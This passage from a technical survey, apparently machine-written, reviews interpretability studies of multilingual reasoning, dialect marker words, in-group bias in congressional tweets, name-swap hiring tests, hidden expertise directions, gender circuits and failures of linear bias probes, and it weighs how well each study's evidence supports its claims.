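The experiments of Punglia and colleagues show how hard the last condition is to meet. They weakened the language directions in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and strengthened them near the output, a method other researchers had proposed to help the model reason in any language. The most successful version raised accuracy on maths problems from 62.8 to 65.8 per cent. But the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8 to 80.6 per cent, and the share that were both correct and in that language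 fell from 62.6 to 53.8 per cent. The gain may therefore have come from switching languages rather than better reasoning. Giving the unedited model worked examples in English also raised accuracy slightly and made most answers switch language. A version that weakened and then strengthened only one direction raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the problem's language by 1.6 points, but Punglia and colleagues chose that version using the same problems they used to evaluate it.

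### Marker words from dialect classifiers

Feature attribution instead identifies which words reveal the language of a text. In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024) trained XLM-R to distinguish pairs of related varieties, such as Sicilian and Italian or the Mandarin of mainland China and Taiwan. Their main method, *leave-one-out*, scores each word by how much the predicted probability changes when it is removed. They kept the top words from correctly classified sentences, discarded those that appeared for both varieties, and ranked the rest by how characteristic they were. Dialect researchers can use the resulting list of marker words without having named any property in advance.

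As one of several checks on the lists, they gave a new classifier only the three highest-scoring words of each sentence. It reproduced 93 per cent of the original predictions for Mandarin and 95 per cent for Sicilian and Italian. This shows that the words are informative, but without a comparison with random words it is weak evidence that the original classifier relied on them. Mainland texts use simplified characters and Taiwanese texts use traditional ones, so almost any three words might be enough to tell them apart.

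People who knew the varieties also judged the top 20 words. About 89 per cent of the Mandarin words belonged only to the variety they were listed for, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for a list based on word frequencies alone. The figure for Sicilian was 45 per cent, from a single annotator. These judgements measure how plausible the lists are, not how faithful they are to the model.

The third check used markers already known from the linguistic literature or word lists. In the Mandarin texts, leave-one-out highlighted these markers in only 33 to 39 per cent of their occurrences on average, though never as evidence for the wrong variety. Xie and colleagues attribute the low rate to the many other markers in the same sentences, most of which their annotators confirmed. Leave-one-out is especially prone to missing a word when other words provide the same evidence, as with "wonderful" and "superb"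 in the film review.

A list of words can also fail to show which features of the words matter. Present-tense plural verbs end in *-et* in some Low Saxon dialects and in *-en* in others. Explanations for the *-et* dialects included only 1 per cent of the words with that ending. Explanations for the *-en* dialects included 19 per cent of the words in *-en*, but also 24 per cent of those in *-et*, so the explanations provided no evidence that the classifier had learned the rule. Xie and colleagues suspect that too many other words share the *-et* ending. They also note that their method may miss differences in syntax, sound and meaning.

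The Mandarin lists have a similar ambiguity. They include the mainland and Taiwanese words for "software", which differ in both vocabulary and script, so a high score does not show which difference the classifier used. Converting the mainland texts to traditional characters while keeping their vocabulary would separate the two. If the classifier then labelled the converted texts Taiwanese, it would be relying mainly on the script.

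## Counterfactual probing of bias

Bias is harder to check than whether a word is Spanish, because texts don't come labeled with how biased they are. Govindarajan and colleagues avoided this problem by defining bias as a difference between how people write about their own group and how they write about others, so praise can be as biased as insults.

They started from a hypothesis in psychology that people describe the good deeds of their own group and the bad deeds of others in more abstract terms. "She is generous" suggests a lasting trait, while "she paid for his lunch" reports a single event. The researchers replaced these notions with two properties of a whole sentence. *Affect* is whether the writer feels warmly about the person mentioned or approves of what that person does, and *specificity* is how much detail the sentence gives. They expected writers to be less specific when praising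 their own group or criticizing the other than when criticizing their own group or praising the other.

### Affect and specificity in tweets

The texts came from *How people talk about each other* (Govindarajan, Atwell and colleagues, 2022), which collected tweets in which one member of the US Congress mentions another. A tweet is *in-group* if both members belong to the same party and *out-group* otherwise, so these labels required no human judgement. Anger and disgust made up 29 per cent of the emotion labels for out-group tweets and about 1 per cent for in-group tweets. But many out-group tweets are friendly, and some reveal the difference in party only through a word such as "bipartisan".

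For the probing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERTweet, a masked model trained on 850 million tweets, to predict the group label with the mentioned person's name hidden. Annotators judged the affect of 3,033 tweets and rated 75 per cent of them positive. An automatic tool scored specificity from 1 to 5. The in-group label had a correlation of 0.2 with affect and −0.07 with specificity.

The researchers then used AlterRep to push the hidden states in layer 11 towards one side of each property. They edited a random 30 per cent of each tweet's tokens and increased the number of INLP rounds step by step.

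| Push towards | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|
| Positive affect | Nearly all tweets become in-group after 32 rounds |
| Negative affect | Fewer tweets become in-group, with a slower change |
| Higher specificity | No different from random directions |
| Lower specificity | All tweets become in-group after 48 rounds |

Affect changed the prediction in both directions, as expected if the classifier relies on it. But its effect was the same for detailed and vague tweets, so the predicted interaction between affect and specificity did not appear.

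The result for affect has the same weakness as edits to grammatical number in BERT's last layer. By layer 11 of 12, the fine-tuned network has probably separated in-group from out-group tweets. Affect correlates with that label, so the push may change the answer directly. Training the probe on tweets in which affect does not predict the group would reduce this risk.

### Why "inconclusive" does not mean "unused"

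Govindarajan and colleagues call the result for specificity inconclusive, meaning the experiment did not show whether the classifier uses specificity. Concluding that the classifier does not use it would require an edit that clearly changed specificity without changing the prediction.

Pushing towards higher specificity had no effect, but the researchers did not check with a separate probe whether the edited states had become more specific. Pushing towards lower specificity had an effect only after so many rounds that damage to the model could plausibly explain it. In the affect experiment, the results were already erratic after 40 rounds, which the researchers attribute to the destruction of the underlying language model. Fine-tuning had done some damage before the edits. For the blank in a tweet beginning "Happy ____", the original BERTweet suggested "birthday", while the fine-tuned version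 suggested "sworn".

Random directions did not turn every tweet into an in-group tweet, so general damage does not fully explain the result. The specificity directions may still encode something else, since the automatic tool bases its scores partly on surface features of the words.

The weak correlation in the data doesn't settle the question either. If low specificity suggests the in-group in friendly tweets and the out-group in hostile ones, as the hypothesis predicts, the two patterns can partly cancel out. A classifier could then use specificity in both cases even though the overall correlation is close to zero.

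### Swapping names and demographic terms

Most tests of bias use counterfactual inputs and don't alter the hidden states. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the design to a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés and found that racially suggestive names changed the callback rate. Tests of language models use the same design. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and changes only the applicant's name in each résumé.

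A name-substitution test directly measures how much the output changes when one name replaces another in a given prompt. It needs no probe, and the edited text is as natural as the original. If the model scores one applicant lower than an otherwise identical applicant with a different name, it has treated them differently, regardless of how it computed the scores.

It is hard to tell which property caused a difference in the model's output. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that names also suggest social class, region and when a family immigrated, so the model is responding to this mixture rather than to race alone. Changing a demographic term can also change which words are grammatical. In Spanish, grammar requires the feminine "ingeniera" (engineer) after "Ella es" ("She is"), whatever the model associates with women. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) therefore leaves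 both the subject and the occupation blank and has the model choose between "él/ingeniero" and "ella/ingeniera", both of which are grammatical.

Results also depend on how the question is asked. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Having the model rank the applications instead of rating them had effects about as large as those of the names.

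Sometimes there is no name or demographic term to swap. *Guilt by Association* (2026) added stereotypically feminine concepts to a scene without linking them to the person described. The share of responses that called the person female rose from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent.

A model may also have learned to treat the versions alike only in the simple prompts that auditors use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, to a hiring task. Models that had seemed fair in simpler tests then showed differences of up to 12 per cent by race and gender.

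If a model gives the same answer to two prompts that differ only in an attribute such as race, this doesn't show that it ignores the attribute, because mentioning the attribute may have changed both answers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to prompts that mention race and gender with answers to prompts that leave them out. Telling the model to disregard race and gender mostly narrowed the gap between groups, but it moved the answers further from those the model gave when the prompt left them out. A test that only swapped one group for another would have shown the narrower gap but not this shift.

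### A hidden measure of expertise

If a model has learned not to show a difference, its hidden states may still contain one. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences in how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B represent a user's expertise. They wrote one set of sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another typical of novices. The difference between the average hidden states for the two sets gave them a direction $e$. A user's expertise score is the position along this direction of the last token's hidden state $h$:

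$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

To test the direction, they asked the models questions from 20 professions and added a multiple of $e$ to a middle layer. Pushing towards "expert" made the answers harder to read by two standard readability formulas, and pushing towards "novice" made them easier. The score also rose for nearly every profession when the user's stated job matched the question.

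They then changed only the user's description, as in "For reference, I'm a woman". Gemma-2-2B had higher expertise scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B had high scores for low-income, Hispanic and Black users, so the differences do not always follow familiar stereotypes. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations inside the models.

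The paper's evidence doesn't clearly support this conclusion. According to one caption, there were no significant differences between gender and race groups, but it is unclear whether this refers to the hidden scores, the reading levels or both. In a second task, the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. The main text reports hidden differences between groups here too, but the appendix reports no significant ones. For Gemma-2-9B, the average scores of the four groups were all between 67.0 and 67.3. The hiring task therefore isn't a second example of hidden bias behind equal outputs.

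Pushing along the expertise direction did change hiring rates, shown here in per cent:

| Model | Push towards novice | No edit | Push towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that it explains them. In Llama-3-8B, the rejected applicants had slightly higher expertise scores than the accepted ones, although a push towards "novice" more than halved the hiring rate. In the question task, the researchers also used large pushes, mostly adding or subtracting $5e$, which is five times the distance between the average expert and novice sentences. A demographic difference in the score could be far too small to have a similar effect.

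A hidden difference may therefore affect behaviour in several ways, or not at all. Later layers may not use it, or another difference may offset it. It may affect something nobody measured, since reading level captures little of what makes an answer good or condescending. Its effect may appear only with other prompts, as the differences in Karvonen and Marks's hiring task did. A more informative test would shift one group's score by exactly the amount that separates it from another group's and measure the change in output. If the output stayed the same across a wide range of realistic prompts, the hidden difference would be little cause for concern.

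### Stereotypes and facts about gender

Gender should affect some predictions. In "The sister is nice, isn't ____", the word "she" follows from the meaning of "sister", but in "The nurse is nice, isn't ____" it follows only from a stereotype. Editing gender in the hidden states could affect both predictions, so a changed pronoun alone is not evidence of bias.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested how far Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B separate gender stereotypes from factual knowledge of gender. They first looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections that reproduce at least 80 per cent of a model's behaviour on a task, using a version of integrated gradients that scores connections between components instead of input words. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's performance at predicting gender from pronouns, where no stereotype is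 involved.

They then used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions, and set the top 50 to zero. The table shows Llama's average probabilities, in per cent, before and after this edit.

| Predicted word | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7 → 47.0 | 91.5 → 79.9 |
| Opposite gender | 28.9 → 23.8 | 7.2 → 12.4 |
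| Neutral word | 3.4 → 29.2 | 1.3 → 7.8 |

The edit weakened the stereotypes, mostly in favour of neutral words such as "they", but it also made the model worse at facts about gender. It would look like a success on a benchmark with only stereotype prompts. Veloso and Schütze describe stereotypical and factual gender as severely entangled, but the overlap is only partial, because the expected answer lost about 21 points on stereotype prompts and 12 on factual ones.

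Counterfactual probing also needs to separate gender stereotypes from facts about gender. If researchers train a probe on sentences about women and men, AlterRep will push "nurse" and "sister" along the same direction. Researchers can use factual prompts to measure selectivity, since an edit aimed at stereotypes should leave the model's predictions on those prompts unchanged.

### When bias probes fail

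Edits of this kind depend on a probe that can detect the property. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes to detect gender, race, religion and age in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. On pairs of sentences that differed only in a term such as "man" or "woman", every probe had an AUC of 1.000, meaning it ranked practically every pair of examples from different groups correctly. When only 30 per cent of the sentences contained such a term, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

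The models were the same in both tests, so the fall says nothing about how biased they are. Hai and Li gave the neutral sentences random labels, which no probe can predict. Suppose a probe always recognises the demographic terms and places neutral sentences between the two groups. It then ranks a pair correctly if at least one of the two sentences contains a term, and has to guess if neither does. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sentences contain a term, the best possible AUC is

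$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

For $\alpha = 0.3$, this is 0.755, only slightly above the measured values. Hai and Li derive a more general formula for groups that overlap, and prove that nonlinear probes can't beat it under their assumptions.

If few sentences contain a relevant term, a probe may find nothing even in a model that clearly encodes the attribute. Hai and Li calculate that in a set of 300 sentences, at least 5 or 6 per cent must contain such a term for a probe to have a reasonable chance of detecting the attribute. They recommend calling a null result below this limit "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

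A perfect score shows that the hidden states distinguish "man" from "woman", which any competent language model needs to do, so it is no better as a measure of bias.

Hai and Li's leakage test comes closer to measuring a stereotype. They took 160 sentences about a "person" or "individual" in one of 16 professions, with no gendered words, and labelled each by whether men or women dominate the profession. They applied the probes they had trained only on sentences with explicit gender terms. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models, so sentences about professions dominated by women tended to resemble sentences about women.

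Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences reached 1.000, but this result is less informative because they could have memorised the labels of the 16 professions. No combination of profession and sentence frame appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same profession could appear in both with different frames. The first result avoids this problem because those probes were not trained on neutral sentences. Even so, it shows only that a probe can detect the stereotype, not that any prediction depends on it.

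### Two answers about one bias

Word swaps and hidden-state edits can give different results even if both work perfectly. Suppose a hiring model represents each applicant with three numbers, $q$ for qualifications, $g$ for gender and $c$ for social class. The name "Anna" sets both $g$ and $c$ to 1, and "Peter" sets both to −1. The table compares two ways the model might compute its logit.

| Logit | Change when "Peter" replaces "Anna" | Change when an edit flips only $g$ |
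|---|---|---|
| $2q + g - c$ | 0 | −2 |
| $2q + c$ | −2 | 0 |

The first model uses gender, but swapping the names doesn't reveal this because the effect of class cancels it out. The second model ignores gender, so the difference that appears when the names are swapped comes entirely from class. The name swap tests whether a model treats Anna and Peter equally, and the edit helps explain why it does or doesn't.

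An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, compared name swaps with hidden states on the same task. They inserted 470 first names into biographies from 28 occupations and asked four models to name each person's occupation. Names more common among women made Llama-3.1-8B better at recognising dietitians (a correlation of 0.68) and worse at recognising pastors (−0.55).

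They also measured how feminine each name's hidden state was, using a direction derived from word pairs such as "she" and "he". For each occupation, they calculated how closely this measure tracked the probability of the correct answer. Across occupations, the rank correlation between these results and those of the name swaps was 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. The internal results missed the bias for nurses and journalists, and suggested a bias for physicians and accountants that did not appear in the models' answers.

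An and colleagues read the hidden states but did not edit them, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the gender direction caused the answers. The direction was also an imperfect measure of gender. On its own, it predicted whether a name was more common among women or men with 68 to 81 per cent accuracy, depending on the model.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also edits the model's hidden states, using the average difference between those for prompts with White and Black names to turn approvals into denials. Differences between names from the same racial group were much less effective, which suggests that the effect depends on race rather than on just any change of name. But those differences were also much smaller, so part of the contrast may come from the size of the edit. As with the expertise direction, the edit shows what the model would do if its hidden states were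 changed this way, while the name swap shows what it does with an actual applicant.

The two methods are more informative together. If a swap changes the output and removing the property from the hidden states eliminates that change, the property probably accounts for it. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested this in language models that recommend items to users, using mean projection to remove the difference between the hidden states for female and male versions of the same prompts. It concluded that the gender direction was readable but not the only source of the differences in recommendations. The remaining differences could come from gender information that the projection missed, or from other associations that changed with the user's stated gender.
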